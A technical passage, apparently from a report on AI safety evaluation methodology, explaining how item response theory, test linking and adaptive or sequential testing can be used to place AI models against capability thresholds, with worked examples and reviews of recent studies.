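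Dhar and colleagues used leading open models under 20 billion parameters that worked with their test software, not a random sample of models. This was sensible for their purpose, but different items may drift for the largest closed models. If an institute's old group consists mostly of small open models and its new group mostly of large closed ones, apparent drift over time may be a difference between the two kinds of model.

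Leaks also spread differently among AI models than among pupils. A leaked exam paper usually reaches only some pupils, so examiners can compare them with the rest of their year. When test items appear on a popular website, most later models may train on them, which leaves few unexposed models of similar ability for comparison. The problem is worst for the first model to approach a safety threshold, which is the model that matters most and may have no equals at all. If it does surprisingly well on some items, a comparison between groups can't show whether those items have drifted or the model is unusually good at what they test.

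## Linking new tests to an old scale

Evaluators have to replace a test once models pass nearly all of it or many of its items have leaked, and the new scores have no obvious relation to the old ones. If a model passed 80% of last year's cyber test and its successor passes 60% of this year's harder one, the successor may be more or less capable. Comparing averages can't show which, because averaging treats all items as interchangeable, as Federiakin points out in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025). Calibrating the new test by itself doesn't help either, since each calibration has its own zero and unit. Linking the two tests requires items that appear in both or models that have taken both.

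Anchor items appear unchanged in both the old test and the new one. If each calibration sets its models' average ability to 0 and the anchors look two units easier in the new calibration, the new models are two units more able on average, as long as the anchors' actual difficulty has not changed. The Stanford textbook *AI Measurement Science* calls the ideal behind such comparisons "test-free measurement", meaning an ability estimate that doesn't depend on the particular items used.

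An evaluator can also link the tests through shared models, by running some old models on the new test. Because these models' abilities on the old scale are already known, their results show where the new items lie on it. This works because an old model's ability is unchanged when the evaluator retests it, which an examination board can't assume of its students.

Both methods need overlap in the middle of the range. A model at θ = 1 passes an item with b = 6 and a = 1 only 0.7% of the time, so it has about an even chance of failing a hundred attempts in a row. If it does, the evaluator learns only that the item is hard. Anchors that every new model passes are equally uninformative. It therefore makes sense to introduce new items while the old ones still separate the best models.

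### Mean-sigma linking

Linking two calibrations means finding the multiplier A and the shift B for which θ on the old scale equals A × θ on the new scale + B. The simplest way is to compare the mean and the standard deviation (sigma) of the anchors' difficulties in the two calibrations:

A = SD(old b) / SD(new b)

B = mean(old b) − A × mean(new b)

Take four anchors. The last column shows what the new calibration would find if item 4 had leaked.

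| Anchor | Old difficulty | New difficulty | New difficulty if item 4 leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean | 3.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| SD | 1.12 | 0.56 | 0.35 |

Without the leak, A is 2 and B is 3.5 − 2 × 0.25 = 3. A model at 0.25 on the new scale is therefore at 3.5 on the old one. A cut score of 4 on the old scale becomes (4 − 3)/2 = 0.5 on the new scale, which represents the same ability.

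With the leak, A rises to 3.16 and B to 3.5. The model at 0.25 now converts to 4.3, above the cut score, although its true ability is 3.5. A model exactly at the cut score would convert to 5.1. The errors are this large because the leak affects both A and B. It makes the anchors easier on average, which raises B. It also brings the hardest anchor's difficulty closer to the others, which raises A by making the new unit look larger than it is. If A had stayed at 2, the error would have been only 0.5.

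Mean-sigma linking assumes that no anchor has drifted relative to the others, and it gives every anchor's difficulty the same weight, even if the estimate is imprecise. The drift checks described earlier would probably catch one drifted anchor among many, but they would not reliably detect that half the anchors had leaked.

### Characteristic-curve linking

An item that almost every model fails might have an estimated difficulty of 6 in one calibration and 8 in the next. Mean-sigma linking treats this as a discrepancy of two units. But a model at θ = 2 would pass the item 1.8% of the time in the first case and 0.2% in the second (with a = 1), so the two calibrations predict nearly the same observable results.

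Characteristic-curve linking compares predicted scores instead of difficulties. The expected score on the anchors at ability θ is the sum of their pass probabilities, and the test characteristic curve plots this score against θ. The old and new calibrations each give a curve, and the method chooses A and B to bring the new curve as close as possible to the old one, usually by minimising the sum of squared gaps over a range of abilities. Martha Stocking and Frederic Lord published the best-known version in 1983, and an earlier version by Tomokichi Haebara compares the curves item by item.

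In the leak example, if every anchor has a discrimination of 1 on the old scale, this method would place a model that is exactly at the cut score of 4 at about 4.6, which is too high but closer than mean-sigma's 5.1. The method takes discrimination into account and is less sensitive to badly estimated extremes, but it also assumes that the anchors work as they did before. If they have become easier, it will match a curve that has moved.

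Neither method gives much information about abilities far from the anchors. If the estimate of A is 10% too large, the ability estimate for a model three units above the average anchor will be 0.3 units too high. Anchors for a safety threshold should therefore include items on both sides of the cut score, which is difficult when no model has reached that score yet.

### Recalibrating everything, or holding the old items fixed

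An evaluator can put all old and new results into one table and estimate every ability and difficulty together, instead of calibrating each set separately. Psychometricians call this concurrent calibration. Each item that both generations of models attempted has a single difficulty, which puts both generations on the same scale, so the evaluator doesn't need to estimate the linking constants A and B.

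If the IRT model holds, joint recalibration makes the best use of the data. But if a shared item has leaked, its fitted difficulty falls between the old and new values. The old models then do worse on the item than the fit predicts and the new models do better, so the fit underestimates the old models' ability and overestimates the new models'. New data can therefore change old results, and a cut score of θ = 4 may stand for a different ability after each refit. The evaluator can limit this by defining the cut score through something in the table, such as a 60% expected score on a named set of items, and recalculating its position on the scale after each refit.

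In fixed-parameter calibration, the evaluator keeps the difficulty and discrimination of each old item at their earlier values, uses the anchors to estimate the new models' abilities, and fits only the new items. This puts the new items on the old scale, so old ability estimates don't change and the cut score can remain at 4. The evaluator can also place a single new model on the scale. Federiakin notes that psychometric modelling generally needs many test takers and is infeasible for a developer who has only one model, but that developer can still use items that somebody else has calibrated on other models.

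This method has a weakness: it assumes the old parameters are still correct. If two of ten anchors have leaked and become one unit easier, new models near the anchors' difficulty will look about 0.2 units too able. The new items' difficulties are estimated from those models' results, so the new items will look about 0.2 units too hard. Discarding the leaked anchors later doesn't remove this error from the new items' difficulties, so the next generation of models will look too able when they pass those items. An evaluator who uses this method should compare predicted and actual pass rates on every anchor at each step, before fixing any new item's difficulty.

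### A trial with 400 language models

In *Growing Pains* (2026), Habba, Itzhak and colleagues applied fixed-parameter calibration to language models, which they say nobody had done before. They wanted to be able to expand a benchmark suite without rerunning earlier models. They tested the method on results from 395 models on the six datasets of the Open LLM Leaderboard, and from 428 models on the knowledge test MMLU, treating its 57 subjects as separate datasets.

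Their IRT model allows for several abilities. An AI model's θ is a list of numbers, and each item has a matching list of discriminations, so a maths problem can depend mostly on one ability and a commonsense question on another. They first fitted the IRT model to a set of reference models' results on one dataset. They grouped the dataset's items into clusters with similar parameters and picked the most representative item in each cluster as an anchor. Then they added other datasets one at a time, fitting each one's items with the existing anchors' parameters held fixed and choosing new anchors from it. To evaluate a further model, they gave it only the anchors, estimated its abilities, and predicted its score on each full dataset.

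With 100 anchors per dataset, the predictions were off by 2 to 3 percentage points on average, and the error stayed about the same as the chain of datasets grew. Joint recalibration did no better, although it needed more evaluations with each added dataset because it evaluated all the accumulated anchors again. The predicted model rankings correlated with the true rankings at 0.9 or higher. The table compares the methods by this rank correlation. In random sampling, the evaluator averages a model's results on randomly chosen items from the new dataset.

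| | Leaderboard, 25 anchors | Leaderboard, 100 anchors | MMLU, 10 anchors | MMLU, 100 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| Joint recalibration | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Fixed parameters | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.98 |

IRT helps most when there are few anchors. The 0.98 on MMLU is less impressive than it looks, because some subjects have only about 100 questions, so 100 anchors cover the whole subject. On the leaderboard, by contrast, 100 anchors were 1% of the largest commonsense test and less than 12% of the smallest dataset.

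Choosing the items with the highest discrimination as anchors gave much larger errors than choosing anchors from clusters. High-discrimination items tend to bunch together in one part of the scale and measure poorly elsewhere.

The method also needs many reference models. On the leaderboard, results were unstable with 25 models and became reliable at about 100, though 25 were enough on MMLU. Habba and colleagues conclude that accurate results require at least dozens of models. An institute that wants to calibrate very hard cyber items will struggle to find dozens of models that pass any of them.

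More importantly, Habba and colleagues simulated the sequence of datasets by adding existing datasets and results in random order. In practice, a new generation of frontier models is much stronger than the models used to calibrate the anchors, and the anchors could have leaked in the months between. The trial therefore shows that keeping old parameters fixed loses little accuracy when those parameters are still right, but it doesn't test what happens when they are wrong.

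The effect of a 2-to-3-point error on a cut score also depends on the pass rate. On a curve with a = 1, an error of 2.5 points corresponds to 0.1 units of ability at a pass rate of 50% but about half a unit at 95%. A list of several abilities has no single cut score, so an evaluator would first have to decide how strength in one ability offsets weakness in another.

### How errors add up over several tests

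Even honest, unleaked anchors drift a little. Suppose the drifts have a standard deviation of 0.3 units and are independent of one another, with as many items getting harder as easier. If both calibrations use the same unit, the link depends only on the average drift, and with n anchors the standard error of that average is

0.3 / √n

which is 0.1 for nine anchors. If the institute replaces its test again and again, linking each test only to the one before, the errors of the links accumulate. Independent errors add as squares, so k links have an error of 0.1 × √k, and nine links have an error of 0.3.

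The cut score has to be converted through the same chain. In the mean-sigma example, a cut score of 4 on the first test became 0.5 on the second. Suppose a third test has A = 0.8 and B = 0.9 relative to the second. The cut score on the third test is then (0.5 − 0.9)/0.8 = −0.5. The standard hasn't changed, but someone who saw only the numbers 4, 0.5 and −0.5 might conclude that the institute had become much stricter. Errors have to be converted too. An error of 0.1 on the second test's scale equals 0.2 on the first's, because A is 2 for the link between those two tests.

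After nine links with a total error of 0.3, the 95% interval around the translated cut score extends about 0.6 units on each side. On an item with a = 1 whose difficulty equals the cut score, a model right at the threshold could have a predicted pass rate anywhere from 35% to 65%. This uncertainty comes from linking alone, and any error in measuring the model adds to it.

Adding anchors reduces the error slowly. To bring the error of nine links down to 0.1, the institute would need 81 anchors per link. Skipping links often takes less effort. Nine anchors from the first test can link it directly to the tenth if they are still secret and informative. The error of that link is 0.1 if the anchors' total drift is no larger than before. Running an old model on the newest test can also provide a direct link if the model passes some of the items.

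The calculation underestimates the error if the drifts are related. Nine anchors in three groups of three similar tasks, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, give the same precision as about four and a half independent anchors, which raises the error after nine links from 0.3 to 0.42. A bias in one direction is worse because it doesn't average out. If leaks make the anchors 0.1 units easier at every link, models' abilities will be overestimated by 0.9 units after nine links, however many anchors there are.

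### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a joint recalibration that treats each benchmark as a single item and relies on shared models. The version in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the possible scores were missing. The earliest language models would score zero on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, and nearly all recent models would ace the commonsense test WinoGrande. Models from the years between connect these two ends because they have useful scores on benchmarks that overlap with both.

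The link is weakest at the top of the scale. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them and most of the scores therefore lie on the flat part of the curve. Epoch AI now includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. This excludes models with uninformative results, but a model could also be too strong to be included until someone adds harder benchmarks.

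Epoch AI fixes the values of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so these two models have no error bars. The error bars for any other model show the uncertainty in its position relative to these two.

If a developer required stronger safeguards from 165 on the index, no one could tell from the score alone what a model at that level can do. Nguyen and Fithian contrast the index with time horizons, which express ability in terms of an outside quantity, human time. Because the index doesn't rely on an outside quantity, it can combine many more benchmarks, but its values are harder to interpret. Ho and colleagues tried to convert the index into time horizons afterwards. Their formula, exp(3.69C − 4.58), where C is ability on their scale, fits fairly well (R² = 0.85) and gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours, compared with METR's 2 hours 17 minutes. But Naam's comparison with companies' internal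 data suggested that such a conversion can be very inaccurate when extrapolated.

A general index may also miss a dangerous model. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models can score low despite being very capable in their own field, so a model built for biology could stay below 165 while giving real help with weapons. Epoch AI has separate indices for some domains, including one for cyber that uses many benchmarks outside the general index. It is better to set a cut score on a domain index, but someone still has to connect the score to harm, for example by checking how models that experts have already judged dangerous score on that index.

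The number can also change with each refit, and a company that calculates its own version gets a different scale. According to *Epoch AI*, a web page that summarises Anthropic's testing of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. The public data and the internal benchmarks are only loosely linked because few results connect them.

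Anthropic's threshold of doubled research speed depends more on the scale's unit than on its zero point. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR measured a 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's version of the index and cautioned that the cause of the acceleration is uncertain. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets the evidence as a sign that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not work on this study.

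Linking error could affect a result this close to 2. As models improve, their scores come to depend mostly on harder benchmarks. If the fit stretched the scale on those benchmarks by 10% relative to the older ones, recent gains would appear 10% larger than they were, and the true acceleration would be about 1.7. If it compressed the scale by 10%, the true figure would be about 2.1. On a chart, a stretched scale looks the same as faster progress. Epoch AI considers its scale linear, so ten points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. Lewis disputes this in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, but a bad link could distort the result even if Epoch AI is right.

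### How METR changed its tasks

METR faced the same problem with its time horizons. Its *Progress Report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, which was too short to measure the newest models. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228.

Time horizons depend on the choice of tasks, although in principle they need no linking because an hour of human work is the same unit on any test. If the new eight-hour tasks are easier for models than the old ones, a model's measured horizon rises even though the model hasn't changed. METR publishes results from versions 1.0 and 1.1 as separate series, and anyone who compares figures across the two may mistake a change of tasks for progress. Comparing the results of models that appear in both series, such as GPT-4, shows how much the revision itself moved the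 figures.

The estimated pace of progress rose markedly with the revision. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the release, reports that METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. METR had earlier estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew a little over threefold a year. The commentary now puts growth at about tenfold a year, a doubling every 3.6 months. Much of the difference may reflect a real acceleration, since the commentary also dates the slower pace to the years before 2024. But new long tasks mainly affect the strongest models, and if those tasks are easier than their length suggests, the whole trend becomes steeper. Separating the two effects requires comparing the same models over the same period on both sets of tasks.

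Version 1.1 had a larger set of tasks, but by the time of the progress report METR considered it nearly saturated too. For Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans about 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. In May it added a warning that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks, so a developer with a threshold at 40 hours could not have used version 1.1 to decide whether a model had reached it.

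In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published the next update, describing the relevant capabilities in its title as "getting harder to measure". It includes a new index called MCI as well as time horizons. Its new tasks include longer ones and the tests of judgement mentioned earlier, such as designing AI evaluations.

Longer coding tasks can extend the old scale if METR runs enough of the same models on both sets. But every linking method assumes that the old and new items measure the same ability, and judgement tasks may measure a different one. Suppose a new model is three units better than its predecessor at coding but no better at judging research. If coding tasks serve as the anchors, the link places the model three units higher, and its failures on the judgement tasks make those tasks look three units harder than they did for the predecessor, even though the tasks haven't changed.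 An evaluator who sees this pattern should give judgement its own scale and cut score, even though it would start with few items and no history.

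## Adaptive testing around a threshold

Once the items are on one scale, a model doesn't have to attempt all of them. An adaptive test chooses each item based on the answers so far and skips those with a predictable result. It needs an item bank, which is a set of items whose difficulty and discrimination the evaluator has already estimated on other models.

The test then repeats a short loop:

1. Start with a provisional estimate of the model's ability, usually 0.
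2. Among the unused items, find the one with the highest item information, a²P(1 − P), at that estimate.
3. Run the model on that item and record a pass or a failure.
4. Re-estimate the ability from all the answers so far, and calculate its standard error.
5. Stop if the standard error is small enough or the test has reached its maximum length. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Step 4 usually combines the answers with a prior, an assumption about how abilities are distributed. Without one, the best-fitting ability after a single pass would be infinite. Suppose the prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and every item has a = 1. If the model passes an item at b = 0, the estimate rises to 0.40, and the next item should have a difficulty of about 0.4. The estimate then drops to 0.07 if the model fails that item, or rises to 0.74 if it passes.

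The number of items needed for a given precision varies a good deal. Hofmann and colleagues used their method, Fluid Benchmarking, to test one model throughout its training, stopping each test once the standard error fell below the typical gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. The tests needed about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway.

An evaluator who has tested a model's predecessor can start the new test from the predecessor's ability estimate instead of from 0. *A Practitioner's Guide for Variable-length Computerized Classification Testing* (Thompson, 2007) suggests the same for professionals who retake an exam to renew a certificate. This saves a few items, but the old estimate should guide only the choice of the first items. If it is also used in the prior, a short test will underestimate a much stronger successor, because the prior pulls the new estimate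 towards the old one.

### Limits on content and reuse

The loop selects items without regard to their subject. Suppose a bank covers the five stages of creating a biological weapon, and the most informative items for a particular model all concern the first stage. The test could then produce a precise ability estimate without testing the other four. Examiners prevent this by setting quotas, such as at least four items per stage, and picking the most informative item from a stage that is still short of its quota. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang et al., 2026) argues that any shortened benchmark needs such balancing because it may otherwise overemphasise narrow skills.

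Examiners also limit how often they use each item, because otherwise the most informative ones would appear in almost every test. Each use is another chance for the item to leak, and testing a closed model on its developer's servers means sending the items there. ATLAS, the system that Li and colleagues built, therefore picks at random from the five most informative items. Item exposure, the share of tests in which an item appears, stayed below 12%, and the overlap between different models' tests was between 11% and 23%. The exposure figure is presumably an average, because every model gets the same first item, the one whose difficulty is closest to 0.

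### Estimating ability or deciding on a side

An evaluator who uses an adaptive test to measure a model's ability should choose items near the current estimate of that ability, where the outcome is most uncertain. If the evaluator only wants to know whether the model is above a cut score, they should choose items near the cut instead, and can stop as soon as the answer is clear.

Suppose the cut score is θ = 2 and the model's true ability is 0. Measuring that ability with a standard error of 0.2 takes about 100 items with discrimination a = 1 and difficulty b = 0. Showing only that the model is below 2 takes far fewer items, because a rough estimate is enough to rule out an ability that high.

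The two aims also call for different item banks. Thompson explains that a test matched to each examinee's ability needs items of widely varying difficulty, while a test built around a cut needs many items near the cut. Choosing items at the cut also gives every model much the same items, and only the test's length depends on the answers, so Thompson doesn't count such a test as adaptive. Reusing items makes it easier for a safety evaluator to compare models, but it also makes the most valuable items lose their usefulness fastest.

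### The sequential probability ratio test

The usual rule for when to stop testing and make a decision comes from factory quality control, where the statistician Abraham Wald developed it in the 1940s. *The Sequential Probability Ratio Test in Educational Testing* (Eggen, 2008) describes how examiners adapted it.

With the cut score still at θ = 2, the evaluator chooses one ability below the cut, say 1.5, and one above it, say 2.5, and checks after each answer which of the two makes the results so far more likely. If every item has a = 1 and b = 2, a model at 2.5 passes 62% of the time and a model at 1.5 passes 38% of the time. A pass is therefore about 1.65 times as likely from the stronger model, and a failure about 1.65 times as likely from the weaker one. Each pass adds ln(1.65) = 0.5 to the log of the likelihood ratio between the stronger and weaker models, and each failure subtracts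 0.5.

If the evaluator accepts a 5% risk of either error, the test continues until the total reaches one of the bounds

±ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ ±2.94

A lead of five passes gives only 2.5, but a lead of six gives 3.0. So the model counts as above the cut once it has six more passes than failures, and below it once it has six more failures than passes.

The table shows how this test would perform if it could run for as long as necessary.

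| True ability | Chance of a verdict above the cut | Average number of items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Under 0.01% | 8 |
| 1 | 0.2% | 13 |
| 1.5 | 5% | 22 |
| 2 | 50% | 36 |
| 2.5 | 95% | 22 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 13 |

A fixed-length test would need about 43 items per model to achieve the same error rates at abilities of 1.5 and 2.5. The sequential test needs half as many at those abilities and far fewer for models well away from the cut.

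The 5% limit does not apply between 1.5 and 2.5, which examiners call the indifference zone. A model at 2.1 is above the cut score, but this test would wrongly classify it as below the cut 35% of the time. An examination board may not mind, since a candidate at 2.1 is barely better than one at 1.9. If the cut score marks a dangerous capability, it is safer to move the whole zone below it, for example by testing 1 against 2 with items at b = 1.5. A model exactly at the cut is then classified as below it only 5% of the time, although half of the models at 1.5 will trigger a false alarm.

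The two errors also need not have the same limit. Suppose the evaluator keeps the original hypotheses and still accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm at 1.5, but only a 1% risk of missing a model at 2.5. The bounds become

ln(0.99/0.05) ≈ 2.99 and ln(0.01/0.95) ≈ −4.55

The test still places a model above the cut once it has six more passes than failures, but now places it below only once it has ten more failures than passes. For a model at 1.5, the average test length rises from 22 items to about 38.

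The test also needs a maximum length, because the evidence for a model close to the threshold can stay between the two bounds for a long time. An examination board that reaches the maximum can choose whichever result the evidence favors. If a safety evaluation reaches it without crossing either bound, the evaluator should report that the test has not shown the model to be below the threshold.

Eggen tested the method on 5,000 simulated examinees, using a real bank of 250 maths items and a maximum of 25 items per test. For comparison, a second procedure estimated each examinee's ability and stopped when the confidence interval no longer included the cut. It used 15.4 items on average and classified 94.6% of examinees correctly. With 5% error limits and the widest indifference zone, the sequential test used 11.4 items and classified 95.2% correctly. With the narrowest zone, it used 23.2 items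 and classified 95.8% correctly. Many of those tests must have reached the 25-item maximum, which helps explain why the extra items improved accuracy so little.

Later refinements shorten tests further. Eggen cites work by Finkelman, who stopped tests when further answers were unlikely to change the verdict and used about 20% fewer items at the same accuracy. Thompson (2011), in *Termination Criteria for Computerized Classification Testing*, applied a rule that compares the best-fitting ability level on each side of the cut instead of two fixed ability levels, and found it at least as efficient as the existing rules.

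The formula for choosing items seems to matter less. *Effects of Item-Selection Criteria on Classification Testing* (2000) compared three criteria for the sequential test and found very small differences. Even choosing items at the cut rather than at the model's own level can make little difference to the length of the test. For a model at θ = 0, items at b = 2 and b = 0 both move the total by −0.38 on average. The result on the easier item is less predictable, but a failure on it is stronger evidence and subtracts 0.88.

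Evaluators still have good reason to prefer items near the cut when testing AI models. An evaluator who concludes from a failure on an easy item that a model can't do hard ones is relying on the IRT curve that connects them. A model with uneven skills may fail some easy items and pass much harder ones, in which case failures at b = 0 would be misleading evidence about a threshold at 2.

The error rates also hold only if a model's answers are independent given its ability. Suppose the items come in pairs so similar that a model always passes both or fails both. A lead of six items then provides only as much evidence as a lead of three, and a model at 1.5 is placed above the cut 18% of the time instead of 5%. Running the same item several times causes a similar problem, since Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated attempts at an item in METR's data usually all passed or all failed.

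### Trials with language models

Researchers have tried adaptive tests on language models mainly to save money. Hofmann and colleagues tested one such method, Fluid Benchmarking, on six models during training, using 61 to 94 checkpoints of each. They checked how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another benchmark of the same ability. With ten items, Fluid Benchmarking's predicted rank was off by 10.1 places on average, compared with 20.0 for ten random items scored by plain accuracy. With 500 items, the two methods were nearly equal, at 8.3 and 9.1 places.

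In the same comparison, ten random items scored with IRT were off by 14.1 places, so better scoring accounts for more than half of the improvement. Choosing the items adaptively did more to reduce the noise between one checkpoint and the next. Metabench, the best fixed subset that Hofmann and colleagues tried, predicted ranks almost as well with an average of 143 items (off by 8.7 places against 8.6), but its scores fluctuated about three times as much.

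Adaptive selection also avoids mislabelled questions, because they usually have low discrimination. In 100-question tests drawn from MMLU, random selection included 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, while adaptive selection with Fluid Benchmarking included 0.01.

Li and colleagues had many more models to work with, more than 3,000 in all. They calibrated ATLAS on about nine tenths of them, tested it on the rest, and compared each short test's ability estimate with the estimate from the full item bank. Each test had between 30 and 500 items. On HellaSwag, ATLAS used 41 items on average from a bank of 5,600 and had a mean error of 0.157 units of ability, compared with 0.240 for 100 random items. On TruthfulQA, it had an error of 0.064 with 48 items, compared with 0.103 for 100 random items. On WinoGrande, the gain was mostly a shorter test, since ATLAS was as accurate with 70 items as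 metabench was with 133.

These errors are more useful than a rank correlation for setting thresholds because they are in the same units as a cut score. ATLAS aimed for a standard error of 0.1, which would give an average absolute error of about 0.08 if the errors were normally distributed, but the actual average on HellaSwag and WinoGrande was nearly twice that. Li and colleagues used different estimation methods for the short tests and the full bank, which may explain part of the gap. Still, an evaluator who relied on the stated standard error could be too confident that a model was below a cut score.

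The scoring method can also affect whether a model crosses the threshold. Li and colleagues describe two models that both answered 83.3% of WinoGrande correctly but had estimated abilities (θ) of 1.2 and 0.6, because one did better on the harder items. A cut score of θ = 1 would separate the two models, while any cut score based on the percentage of correct answers would put them on the same side.

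In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied Fluid Benchmarking to six safety benchmarks, with results from 29 to 82 models on each. They repeatedly held out ten models, calibrated the items on the others, and checked whether a short test ranked the ten in the same order as the full benchmark. The table gives the average rank correlation, where 1 means identical orders, at the test length where the adaptive test first reached 0.90. The adaptive test never reached 0.90 on SafetyBench.

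| Benchmark | All items | Items used | Adaptive test | Random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | Over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Adaptive testing reduced the number of items needed on AIR-Bench by 99.9%, but much of that reduction reflects how repetitive the benchmark is, since random selection matched it after only about 50 items. On HarmBench, adaptive selection had no advantage. On SafetyBench, random selection reached 0.90 after about 556 items, while the adaptive test was still below 0.90 at 3,000. Spagliardi and colleagues expected adaptive tests to help most on benchmarks whose items vary widely in discrimination, but SafetyBench's items do vary widely,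 so that variation can't be the whole explanation.

Five of these benchmarks measure how safely a model behaves. WMDP is the closest to a capability test, because its questions cover biology relevant to weapons and a correct answer counts as unsafe. On WMDP, the adaptive test did only slightly better than random selection.

A rank correlation of 0.9 is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If a short test puts nine of ten models in the right order but moves the top one down to fourth place, the correlation is still 0.93. That error may be acceptable for a leaderboard, but the top model is usually the one that matters for a capability threshold. Even a perfect ranking wouldn't show which models are above the threshold.

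*Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) presents a test designed solely to rank models. It can use items with continuous scores, such as marks for a translation, and it stops when the order of every neighbouring pair of models is sufficiently certain or when it reaches its testing limit. With 2% of the items, its ranking agreed with the full ranking better than random selection did, by 0.13 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But this stopping rule would devote most of the testing to separating two nearly equal models, even if both were far below a threshold, and it could stop early on a model right at the threshold if no other model was close to it.

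The results of very short tests also depend heavily on which items they include. In *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation*, El Kady, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) cut a benchmark on social bias in images to half and to about an eighth of its length, with five different selections of items at each length. One model's accuracy varied between selections with a standard deviation of 0.8 points at half length and 2.9 points at an eighth. They conclude that evaluators should check whether a shorter test supports each claim it will be used to make. For a threshold, this means checking how often the short test and the full test put a model on different sides of it.

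### Calibration with too few models

All of these methods treat the item parameters as known. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI benchmarks can supply good enough estimates of them. These benchmarks have fewer test takers and far more items than tests for people, and the models' abilities may be skewed or clustered rather than normally distributed.

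Jiang and colleagues simulated benchmark results to test how well four estimation tools recovered the true values behind the data. They based the simulations on item parameters and ability distributions from six language model benchmarks and used three common IRT models. The tools ranged from marginal maximum likelihood, the classical method, to a neural network. Across 18,000 simulation conditions, the classical methods could become impossible to run on large benchmarks. The faster methods still ran, but could give unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few language models or their abilities were not normally distributed.

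This problem is especially serious for adaptive tests because they select the items with the highest estimated discrimination. Some of these estimates are accurate, but others are high only by chance. If an item happens to divide a small group of models perfectly, with every stronger model passing and every weaker one failing, the fit keeps improving as the estimated discrimination increases, so the estimate never settles on a value.

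Suppose the items in the sequential test have a true discrimination of 1 but an estimated discrimination of 2. Each pass then adds 1.0 instead of 0.5, and the test stops at a lead of three. As with the paired items, a model at θ = 1.5 is classified above the cut 18% of the time. A model at 2.5 is classified below it just as often, and the evaluator would still report an error rate of 5%.

The number of AI models needed for calibration depends on the IRT model, the estimation method and the spread of abilities. For tests of people, Thompson cites calibration samples of up to 1,000. Spagliardi and colleagues had 29 models for SafetyBench and held out ten, which left 19 to calibrate 11,435 items. The small sample may have contributed to the poor result, although they also had only 19 for WMDP, where the method worked.

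Evaluators can check for some of these problems. Li and colleagues measured how closely their IRT model reproduced the pattern of answers. On their measure of misfit, values below 0.05 are good and values up to 0.08 are acceptable. ATLAS scored between 0.04 and 0.07, while tinyBenchmarks, an earlier method that estimated up to 15 abilities from 395 models, scored in the hundreds. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) checked that its fitting procedure had converged. It also chose calibration models from every part of the ability range, with a few extra at the top and bottom, which reduces the risk of clusters and gaps.

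An evaluator could also run a small version of Jiang and colleagues' experiment on its own item bank. It would simulate results from the fitted parameters for the same number of models, recalibrate the items on those results, and count how often the new parameters put a model on the wrong side of the cut. This would show how much error the small sample causes even if the IRT model is right, but it wouldn't test whether the IRT model is right.

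*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* recommends a partial remedy, regularisation, which pulls extreme discrimination estimates back towards typical values. Another partial remedy is to get more information from each model. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, use the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer. A model that assigns 45% to the correct option and one that assigns it 5% may both answer wrongly, but the first is much closer to answering correctly. Takayama and Shimizu fit these probabilities together with ordinary pass-or-fail results in a single two-parameter model, so evaluators can include models whose probabilities aren't available.

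In their simulations, adding models with probability data improved the item estimates more efficiently than adding models with only pass-or-fail results. But adding the noisier pass-or-fail results to an already precise set could make the estimates worse, because the method weights every observation equally. When they combined MMLU results from two leaderboards, the ability estimates also shifted systematically with how each leaderboard ran the test. The biggest limitation for safety tests is that many closed models don't provide these probabilities, and a model that reasons at length before answering has no single probability to provide.

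### Models stronger than the item bank

Even a large calibration sample can't be used to estimate how difficult an item is if none of the sampled models passed it. Hofmann and colleagues point out that their method effectively assigns all such items the same maximum difficulty. A new model stronger than all the calibration models will quickly reach these items, and the test then can't distinguish harder ones from easier ones.

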